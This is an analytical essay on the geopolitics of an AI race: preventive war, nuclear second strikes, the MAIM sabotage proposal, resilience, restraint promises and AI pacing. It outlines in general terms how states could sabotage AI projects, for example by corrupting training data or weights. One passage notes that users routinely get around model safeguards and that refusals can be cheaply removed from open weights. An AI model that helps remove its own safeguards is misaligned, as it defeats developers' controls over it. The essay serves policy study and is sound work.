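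A secure second strike can therefore deter an early attack even when power is shifting fast, no promise is believable, and retaliation is not certain.

The highest acceptable risk of retaliation is greater if victory lasts. In the two-period case, a loss of 10 from retaliation is about five times everything at stake. If the prize lasts indefinitely and the loss stays in that proportion, war is worthwhile up to a risk of between 8 and 9 per cent. By this calculation, leaders who believe that AI will settle the world's future permanently should accept over three times the risk that other leaders would.

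The declining state's own arsenal also reduces its reason to attack, because an arsenal that survives the shift in power makes a later war more damaging for the rival. This raises *c*R in the formula. If the rival's loss from a war in the second period were more than about a third, instead of 0.05, attacking now would no longer be worthwhile, even if the rival could not retaliate. A 3 per cent chance that the declining state would retaliate in that later war and inflict a loss of 10 would be enough. The calculation favours this conclusion by assuming that the rival would concede everything it would save by avoiding war. Still, a threatened state that expects to keep even a small chance of retaliating has much less to fear from waiting.

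The model shows when no bargain could prevent war. Even when a bargain exists, governments may miss it because they misjudge each other's strength. The model also treats each state as one person with fixed values, so it leaves out leaders who fear losing office, allies who refuse to help and publics that would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. The only war in the model is one in which the winner takes everything, whereas an attack on an AI programme could be much smaller.

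### Limited attacks on AI projects

Katzke and Futerman think a smaller attack is the real danger. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, they argue, a rival could decide that hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons might destroy enough data centres and chip plants to remove the American lead without starting an all-out war. It would have to act before the superintelligence existed, because by assumption nobody could deter its owner afterwards.

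They consider and reject three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of such an attack. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race against them. The United States might hide the project, but a project that size would be visible in its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself, but only if the race were so close that neither side could spare resources for safety.

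Espionage doesn't solve this problem either. The United States loses the lead it was racing for if China can steal the research, but China has more reason to use force if it can't.

The argument is strong if its assumptions are right, but Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage without defending that assumption. Their third condition is also stricter than necessary, because a rival only has to expect to stay close enough to keep its second strike, not to win the race. If China trailed by six months but could still hide its submarines, it would have good reasons to keep repairing, copying and stealing.

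As further evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a role-playing game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's facilitators have described running 43 sessions over four years, so the pattern doesn't come from a single session. But the players didn't risk the destruction of real cities, so the game is better evidence that people who accept these assumptions find an attack logical than that a real government would order one.

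A limited attack also achieves less than a victory in war. Assume it has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the shift, each state's share depends on its chance of winning a war, and nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 10. With the other numbers from the first example, the attack is worthwhile only if the risk of retaliation is below 0.75 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for all-out war. A limited attack is therefore more tempting than all-out war only if it is less than a third as likely to end in nuclear retaliation. Sabotaging a data centre with malware could easily meet that condition, but bombing dozens of sites in the American or Chinese heartland might not.

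Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that commitment theories of war do not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, unless it destroys one of the states. This criticism applies especially to attacks on data centres. After a successful attack, the victim would be more hostile and would rebuild with better protection, and the attacker would face the same choice again.

Washington think tanks now discuss such attacks. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, urges Washington to run a scenario exercise on whether and how to intervene against a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide variety of tasks at a human level. Stokes thinks that in some circumstances Washington should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, including before China has AGI. Such strikes can tempt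 a leading state that fears losing its position.

Yet the CNAS report also weakens the case for hurrying. It argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. The report divides the contest into four phases (both states pursue AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it) but warns that they may blur together. If nobody can tell when a state is about to get AGI, an attacker can't identify its last chance to act.

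In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but they were part of an existing conflict with the United States, so they are not evidence that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

### How much depends on what leaders believe

Burdette and Demelash are more sceptical than Katzke and Futerman about the chance of war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sets out the four variables in their RAND study:

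- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well the available kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including conflict over excessive demands it might make once it is stronger

The first three have counterparts in the formula. The fourth doesn't, because the formula assumes the rival will exploit all its new power. A government that thinks there is only a 50% chance of this should count half of the loss.

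The revised version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* still concludes that war is unlikely, and that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than one to prevent a monopoly. The first conclusion makes sense because a government would have to expect a large shift in power, fear what its rival would do with it, think that force would work and accept the consequences of using it. If each of these four conditions had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 6 per cent of the time. The second conclusion fits the two-period example, in which the leading state fought over a decline in power that the threatened state accepted.

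According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Someone who holds one of these beliefs will often hold the others, so the average risk could be low even if the risk from one particular government is high. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

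Clark concludes from this that warning leaders about the power of advanced AI may make them more likely to attack, even though most people would think it crazy to leave them uninformed. Leaving them uninformed would probably work badly too, because a president who first understood the problem when a rival was about to succeed would have the same fears as a better-informed one and fewer ways to respond.

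The table uses the first example, with a loss of 10 from retaliation. It shows the minimum probability that the declining state's leaders must assign to the shift in power for war to be their better option.

| Chance that an attack brings nuclear retaliation | How sure leaders must be that the shift is coming |
|---|---|
| None | 43 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 88 per cent |
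| 3 per cent | Even certainty isn't enough |

A small risk of retaliation can thus deter an attack even when a government is quite alarmed about its rival's AI. But the values in the first column are also beliefs. A government that overrates its rival's AI may also overrate its own and conclude that a disarming strike would work. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is impossible, a state might still attack if it thought its rival was close to being capable of one.

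Mistaken beliefs may even be necessary for preventive war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. A state would have good reason not to try to shift the balance of power if a rival could clearly see the attempt and would attack in response. Attacks happen because the rival can't be sure what the state is doing, and so may attack whether or not the state is making such an attempt. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapons programme.

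The same mistake could easily happen with AI, since it's hard for outsiders to tell what a data centre's chips are doing. But the other half of the argument fits AI less well. Saddam could have decided not to build a bomb, whereas companies develop AI for profit, and a government might not be able to stop them all even if it knew that a rival was watching and considering an attack. So a shift in AI power could be both visible and hard to prevent.

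Doubts about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but they could also put leaders off great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a study of preventive action that draws on past power shifts and nuclear programmes. In the table, such doubts lower the second figure, and a leader who is only 50 per cent sure of the shift won't attack if there is even a 1 per cent risk of retaliation.

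Delaney expects China to track American AI closely and doubts that American security could stop it, so Chinese beliefs about American progress should be fairly accurate. Good intelligence makes an error like the one over Iraq less likely, but it won't calm anyone if what it shows is frightening.

### Whether a long ambiguous period is the main danger

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller, calls the ambiguous time before AGI arrives the "pre-AGI zone". She explains why it is so dangerous with the security dilemma, an idea she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When states can't distinguish defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst, and each side's precautions frighten the other. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as examples of the danger of such uncertainty.

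Kreps therefore thinks that fast, visible progress could be safer than slow, secret progress. She imagines AGI more as a forecasting tool than as a weapon. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. If rival governments used similar tools, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move and be less likely to misread each other.

She assumes that governments and competing companies can see a moderate amount of information, such as benchmark results and the scale of training. She also estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since the two chapters appeared in September 2025 has been much closer to Brundage's expectations, so the ambiguous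 period may be short even if no one tries to shorten it.

Shortening the period reduces the total risk of war only if the annual risk doesn't rise too much. A 1 per cent annual risk adds up to about 9.6 per cent over ten years. If faster development cut the period to two years but raised the annual risk to 5 per cent, the total would be about the same. There are reasons to expect a higher annual risk. Faster development would compress the same shift in power into less time, and in Powell's account such rapid shifts make bargains fail. Brundage adds that competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, which makes crises more likely.

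Kreps acknowledges that openness can put a state at a disadvantage if its rival stays secretive, and suggests that China might prefer secrecy for this reason. She is probably right that ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely, but her case for openness is less convincing because states in a race usually try to hide what they are doing.

### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

A state that fears falling behind may also deploy its own AI before it is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this choice. Two states can each deploy AI worth *V* if it works as intended, which it does with probability *π*. If it doesn't, both states suffer a catastrophe with damage *K*. Deployment costs *I*, and the state that comes second gets a share *S* of the benefits.

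leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*K* − *I*

follower's payoff = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*K*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment is worthwhile only if the leader's whole payoff is positive, which requires a larger *V*. Tan calls the range of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region" because states in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

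Suppose the follower gets nothing, the AI has an even chance of being safe, the catastrophe would cost each state 100 and deployment costs 10. States race once the AI is worth more than 20, but deploying it has a positive expected payoff only above 120. At a value of 60, the leader expects −30 and the follower expects −50, so each state prefers to lead. If the catastrophe cost 1,000, they would still race from 20 upwards, while deployment would make sense only above 1,020. The region widens as the danger grows. (The sign is wrong in Tan's printed proof of this, but the result is right.)

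In the example, both states would get 0 if neither deployed, which is better than −30 or −50. They don't choose this because each assumes the other will deploy. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way. An earlier RAND model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes the decision to start racing. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its makers intend, outweighs the advantage of moving first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a series of choices by the United States and China, and finds that accumulating risk can support cooperation.

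Katzke and Futerman also think restraint is possible. In their illustration, if both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will too. The threshold is low because they think racing is disastrous even for the winner. If racing alone scored 9, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Much of the disagreement with Tan is therefore about what states expect of each other.

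Those expectations become more dangerous if each state thinks its own AI is safer. Tan calls the extra reason this gives each state to lead a "saviour premium". Suppose a state gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, going first is worth an extra 10, which equals the cost of deployment. The state would then deploy an AI with no economic value just to keep its rival from going first.

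Tan's model also raises a problem for Kreps's remedy. Tan expects reliable monitoring to make most of the race safer, since each side could see that it had time while neither was close to success. But monitoring would make the last stage more dangerous, because a side that saw its rival getting close might rush out an unsafe system of its own. In practice, the state that is behind might attack instead, an option the model doesn't include.

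Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives and the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The model assumes that the loser of the AI race could not survive in this way, because the winner would dominate it completely and leave it no credible second strike. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a shorter version of the argument, concludes that mutual assured destruction no longer deters and is "merely a baseline condition". Fearon, among others, rejects the model's assumption that the second strike would fail.

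If the second strike survives, the follower presumably keeps more than nothing, but this alone wouldn't end the race. If the follower's share in the example rises to a fifth, the suicide region widens from 20–120 to about 33–150. It disappears only when the share reaches about 45 per cent. A country can protect its independence with a nuclear arsenal, but it can't use one to obtain nearly half of the profits from another country's AI.

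Deterrence would also reduce what the winner could gain. Suppose the AI is worth 60, with 40 coming from being able to dominate the rival and 20 from ordinary economic benefits. If the rival can still retaliate, the 40 disappears. The remaining 20 is below the 33 at which states start to race when the follower keeps a fifth, so both would rather wait, even though the AI is just as dangerous. They would need to be fairly confident that deterrence would last, because with these numbers racing becomes the better choice again once leaders think there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that the second strike will fail.

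## Sabotage threats, restraint and resilience as ways to keep the balance stable

If the threatened state may run out of time before its repairs are ready, governments can try to slow the leading state down, make attacks on AI less useful, or make the lead less frightening. The proposals partly conflict, because one works only if data centres stay vulnerable, while two others would protect them.

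### Sabotage to stop a bid for dominance

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from Hendrycks and colleagues. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because the system would endanger that power whether or not the rival kept control of it. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to start such a project. They think the AI powers are already in this situation and that governments should maintain it deliberately.

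They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the messages of a rival's AI developers and break into their phones.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt training data or model weights, or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable enough that the developer might blame an ordinary bug.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
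4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or the power stations that feed them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would start with milder measures and escalate only if its rival carried on. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They still recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

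Sabotage can give a threatened state more time than its arsenal provides. In an earlier example, a leading state could build submarine-hunting drones in a year, which left its rival's submarines exposed for 2.5 years. If sabotage delayed the drones by another year, the exposure would fall to 1.5 years. Sabotage is especially valuable to a country that can't compete in AI. Delaney suggests that Russia, which has no other way to keep up, may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects.

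### Knowing when to act

A state that relies on sabotage has to notice a dangerous project early enough to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that the things easiest to watch, such as chips and data centres, may be poor measures of progress. Spies may miss a better algorithm, which can matter as much as another data centre. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them.

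Governments could miss a real bid for dominance, or they could attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud-computing service. The second mistake could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and a spy agency identifies 90 per cent of those but also raises a false alarm about 10 per cent of the rest. It would raise 14 alarms on average, of which 9.5, or about two-thirds, would be false.

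Even a state with perfect intelligence on a rival's AI program wouldn't know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the event that triggers retaliation is unmistakable. AI development has no such event if the leading state moves ahead in small steps.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a usable threshold. They propose an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They cite projections that this would take months to years to produce superintelligence, so a rival would have time to interfere. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive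 it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The recursion is the right thing to worry about, but its start may be hard to identify because AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and a company could hand over the remaining tasks one at a time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* also objects that a threshold so close to superintelligence leaves very little room for error. The power-grid example is weaker evidence than it looks. A vague threat may discourage an attack that few governments want to make anyway, but it may not stop research that companies find extremely profitable.

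Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. They imagine AI inspectors that examine a data centre's code and report only whether it is building a forbidden model, so that the owner keeps its trade secrets. MIRI's essay points out that this plan is circular, because a state needs a believable threat to get inspections, but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that is much closer to blackmail.

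### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers watch training closely and can go back to the last good copy if someone corrupts a model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. The essay also draws on role-playing exercises about AI races, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but the essay's author had never seen it stop either of them. The sample of games is small, though the result fits what is known about Stuxnet.

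A state could also make its project harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it might train models across many sites, rebuild what it lost, or move its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think the last option is impractical. By their estimate, an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary data centre takes 18 months, an underground one would take 4.5 to 7.5 years, during which a rival could sabotage the site. Dispersal is more plausible because it can begin with existing data centres.

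The threat of partly successful sabotage may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having an enemy destroy it, so it might as well keep trying.

A simple calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a state from building superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state, an attempt to build it costs 10, and giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage stops the project with probability *q*, an attempt is worthwhile only if 100(1 − *q*) exceeds 10. Sabotage therefore deters the state only if it works more than 90 per cent of the time.

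The threat is stronger if the saboteur can also punish the state for trying. If each failed attempt brings the state a further loss of 40, the required success rate for sabotage falls from 90 to about 64 per cent. MIRI's essay also distinguishes denying a rival its goal from punishing it, and warns that punishment is more likely to lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage threats are useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. And if it rejected every warning and request for inspection, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

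A threatened state also needs to delay the project only long enough to hide its missiles and protect its command links. If each side's sabotage halved the speed of the other's AI research, crews could still build decoys and bury cables at the usual pace. The mutual slowdown that MIRI's author saw in the exercises would not prevent superintelligence, but it might be enough to preserve a second strike.

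### Nuclear threats to protect data centres

The leading state has nuclear weapons too, and it can use them to protect its AI. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

Such a threat doesn't have to be very believable to prevent missile strikes. In the earlier calculation, a limited attack was worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear retaliation was below 0.75 per cent, and China might well think that bombing data centres in Texas carried a higher risk. A nuclear response to a corrupted training run is much harder to imagine, especially if nobody could prove who had corrupted it. Nuclear threats therefore protect a project better against the measures most likely to destroy it than against those that would only delay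 it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project is itself a deterrent. But they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, which won't work if the rival thinks the failure is a bug. A saboteur therefore can't easily hide its involvement and send a warning with the same act.

The deeper disagreement is about what made the Cold War stable. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, in which peace depended on neither side gaining from a first strike because both could retaliate. Under MAIM, each side would stay ready to strike first and watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

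Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, but they think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison doesn't help much with China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They argue more convincingly that the dangers of poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs come from the race itself. If governments never discuss sabotage, they may still resort to it, with less idea of how the other side will respond.

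Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will work in practice by breaking it into three steps:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, but they make it easier to see where people disagree. A six-month delay could also help China even if the United States didn't back down, so on Delaney's figures sabotage has a 42 per cent chance of giving China some extra time. If the United States didn't back down, though, it might retaliate, and the time could be much less useful.

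### AI industries that can survive an attack

Mazarr's alternative is a "Resilient Equilibrium". Its four elements are:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and avoid using new abilities to subjugate each other.
- **Intelligence.** Each learns as much as it can about the other's progress, and about accidents and misuse.
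- **Investment.** The United States keeps up its own AI development so that it never falls far enough behind to panic.
- **Resilience.** Each prepares its AI industry and the rest of society to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important. The aim is to convince an attacker that it can't get away with an attack, because the victim could still retaliate in many ways. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a similar approach. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

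An AI industry is harder to protect than a submarine because it has so many parts, and only the model weights are easy to copy and hide. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing some parts, defending and hardening others, and keeping spares.

Spreading chips across many sites can save a large share of them from an attack. If an attacker could destroy four sites before the defender reacted, a defender with five equal data centres would keep 20 per cent of its chips, while one with the same chips spread evenly across 40 sites would keep 90 per cent. Training one large model across 40 sites is slow and difficult, however, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Running thousands of copies of a finished model is easier, since most copies can work separately. A dispersed industry could probably keep designing decoys and checking command software after an attack, even if it had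 to postpone its next model.

The state would also need spare transformers, cooling equipment and chips. Chips are the hardest to replace. A stockpile would help, but stored chips can't be used for research, and they lose value as newer ones appear.

A resilient AI industry discourages an attack by reducing what the attacker would gain. Even a very resilient one isn't equivalent to a second strike, because surviving data centres can only resume operating, whereas a surviving submarine can destroy cities within an hour. The limited attack in the earlier example had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the shift in power. Once that chance fell to one in three, with the other numbers unchanged, the attacker would gain nothing, even with no risk of retaliation. A defender could therefore be safe from this kind of attack while still being far from invulnerable.

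Resilience can make the balance more or less stable, depending on which state gains it. If the threatened state protects its AI, it can keep repairing its forces after an attack, and so has less reason to strike early. If the leading state protects its AI first, the threatened state loses the option of sabotage and may turn to something more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intentions. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of security so that rivals could see what they were doing.

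Resilience is therefore safest if both states build it at a similar pace and explain their actions. Mazarr's case for resilience also depends on gradual progress. If one side could gain a decisive advantage in a few months, the other wouldn't be reassured just because its own data centres had survived. Some preparation would still be worthwhile for other reasons. Researchers at RAND suggest that being able to manage AI risks could become a strategic advantage as damaging incidents become more common.

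### Promises not to exploit a lead

The leading state could instead try to convince its rival that it won't abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other countries, which the paper defines as using a decisive advantage to threaten their survival.

One approach is to send costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would find too expensive to imitate. Immediate spending can work badly as a signal. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a peaceful government. An aggressive government gains the same 20, plus another 50 from dominating its rival later. If each must spend 15 immediately to appear peaceful, both will do so, and the rival learns nothing. The aggressive government would even be willing to spend more than the peaceful one, because it gains more from avoiding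 the war.

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise is more useful. The United States could stake its reputation, or place assets in escrow that it would lose if it attacked. With 60 in escrow, the aggressive government in the example would no longer gain from domination. But it might be hard to find anyone who could hold the deposit safely, since a state able to dominate the world could probably take it back.

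Patell and Guest identify two problems with all such promises. First, power changes. A deposit that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied, and a state that no longer needs allies may not care about its reputation. Second, intentions can change when a new president takes office or when the same president gains far more power.

A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would remove the option of attacking. The United States could, for example, build AI that could not design weapons capable of disarming a rival, or that refused to do so no matter who asked. China would then not need to trust American leaders.

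Nobody can yet provide such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI models to do things their developers have tried to prevent, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse. China would have to check the models it knew about and make sure no secret ones existed. A model that refused to design weapons might still invent a sensor or material that made them possible, or help build a successor without the same limits. Chips that enforce restrictions on AI might take several years to develop.

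More modest steps are available now. American companies could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave. Diplomats could keep repeating and explaining the promise, which would give China some evidence about whether American intentions were changing. Patell and Guest don't think any one of these measures would be enough, so they suggest combining several.

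They also point out that the United States doesn't have to reassure China completely, because China will be unsure about much else. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 90 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 90 per cent chance that the United States will get it and a 90 per cent chance that it will then trample China. Together these give about a 73 per cent chance of disaster. In the earlier table, a government facing a 1 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation attacked only if it was at least 66 per cent sure of the shift in power. If American promises lowered just the last figure from 90 to 80 per cent, the chance of disaster would fall to about 65 per cent, slightly below that threshold.

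The best argument for restraint is that promising it can stop a frightened government from attacking, even if that government only partly believes the promise. This supports only a limited use of restraint, because a false promise gives the government no protection, so it should keep repairing its forces.

### Limits on interceptors and sensors

States can also agree to limit the weapons that threaten a second strike. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each side 200 interceptors, reduced to 100 in 1974. The United States withdrew in 2002. Hendrycks and colleagues want a comparable understanding that states won't fortify their AI projects, but limits on missile defence would do more to protect the ability to retaliate.

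Limiting interceptors to near today's numbers would allow a threatened state to rely on one or two surviving submarines. The present American system can engage only 11 warheads, so a surviving submarine that launched 60 would get at least 49 through. With ten times as many interceptors, the system could engage all 60 and would let through only two or three on average.

A limit on interceptors in orbit would be fairly easy to verify, because other countries can track and count objects in space. A shield able to neutralize a rival's nuclear arsenal might need 100,000 interceptors, so the rival would notice cheating long before it became dangerous. The main obstacle is political, since the United States would have to accept strict limits on Golden Dome.

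Sensors are harder to limit. A radar satellite that tracks missile trucks can also track cargo ships, and outsiders can't see which software analyses its images. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

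Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable watermarks on their systems or run military AI on distinct hardware. Companies could join to gain access to government contracts and foreign markets. Distinguishing military from civilian AI might make inspections less intrusive, but it wouldn't do much about the software most useful in a disarming strike. A watermark can't show whether a military system has learned to recognise every Chinese launcher, and the system's owner would try hard to keep that secret.

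It may be easier to limit where states use their sensors. During the Cold War, arms-control specialists proposed sanctuaries in which neither superpower would hunt the other's missile submarines, but the two sides never agreed to them. A modern version could keep underwater drones out of certain waters, and the submarines' owner could search those waters for intruders. It would fit the bastions that China and Russia already use.

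### Sharing the benefits and limiting AI itself

A rival that expects to share in the benefits of AI has less reason to attack or race. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, lists technology sharing as one way to make peace more attractive than an attack, and MIRI's essay suggests combining offers of shared benefits with threats. The leading state would transfer less power to a rival by sharing medicines or revenue than by sharing chips, although the rival could spend the money on weapons.

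The leader would probably have to share the benefits generously for sharing alone to end a race. In the earlier example based on Tan's model, the follower needed about 45 per cent of the benefits before the danger disappeared. A smaller share could still help alongside a secure second strike.

Governments could also limit AI development directly. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because neither side could be sure that the other had stopped. They expect states to comply only under threat of sabotage. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can find a chip factory more easily than they can judge what a model can do. This limit would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

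Verification wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose a training run takes three months with all of a country's chips, and the government hides a tenth of them. The run would take 30 months on the hidden chips alone, which gives inspectors a long time to discover it. But training methods keep improving. If they halve the computing power needed every eight months, the same run started 16 months later would take only 7.5 months on the hidden chips. An agreement that set a fixed limit on chips would gradually stop working unless the parties tightened it or also restricted research on training methods.

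If such a limit worked, it would give the threatened state more time than any other proposal, because new methods of attack would appear more slowly while crews could keep digging tunnels and building submarines. The threatened state might still object to an agreement that froze its rival's lead. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

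### Waiting before AI builds its successor

Some AI companies now want to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for American legislation on the most advanced AI. He wants companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The other two principles are a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a slower pace of development overall. He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

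The speed limit is the part most relevant to nuclear stability. It would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports a delay in Anthropic's training, which Parekh puts at six weeks or more, from November to January. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

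These voluntary measures are small compared with the recent acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at double speed would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, even if it stopped completely for six weeks.

Critics worry that a slowdown would help the other side. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Whether China would catch up depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how fast China advances.

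Suppose American companies produce a new generation every six months, and a 75-day wait stretches this to about 8.5 months. If Chinese companies kept to six months, they would gain 2.5 months on each generation. They would close a four-month gap during the second generation and an eight-month gap after a little over two years. With a 14-day wait, closing an eight-month gap would take 16 generations, or more than eight years. These figures probably overstate the gain, because American researchers could work on other things while they waited.

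A one-sided pause lets the other side catch up only if that side can keep advancing on its own, and China might slow down too. Its companies learn from American models, so a later American release could mean a later Chinese one. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips. If losing access to American chips stretched the Chinese interval to a year, as Moonshot reportedly fears, China would fall further behind even if the United States waited 90 days.

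A wait would benefit the threatened state mainly by preventing an explosion in AI research. In the earlier table, a state seven months behind faced a 128-fold gap when capability doubled every month, but only a 3.4-fold gap when it doubled every four months. A speed limit that kept progress near the slower rate would protect the state's second strike far more than postponing each release by a few weeks.

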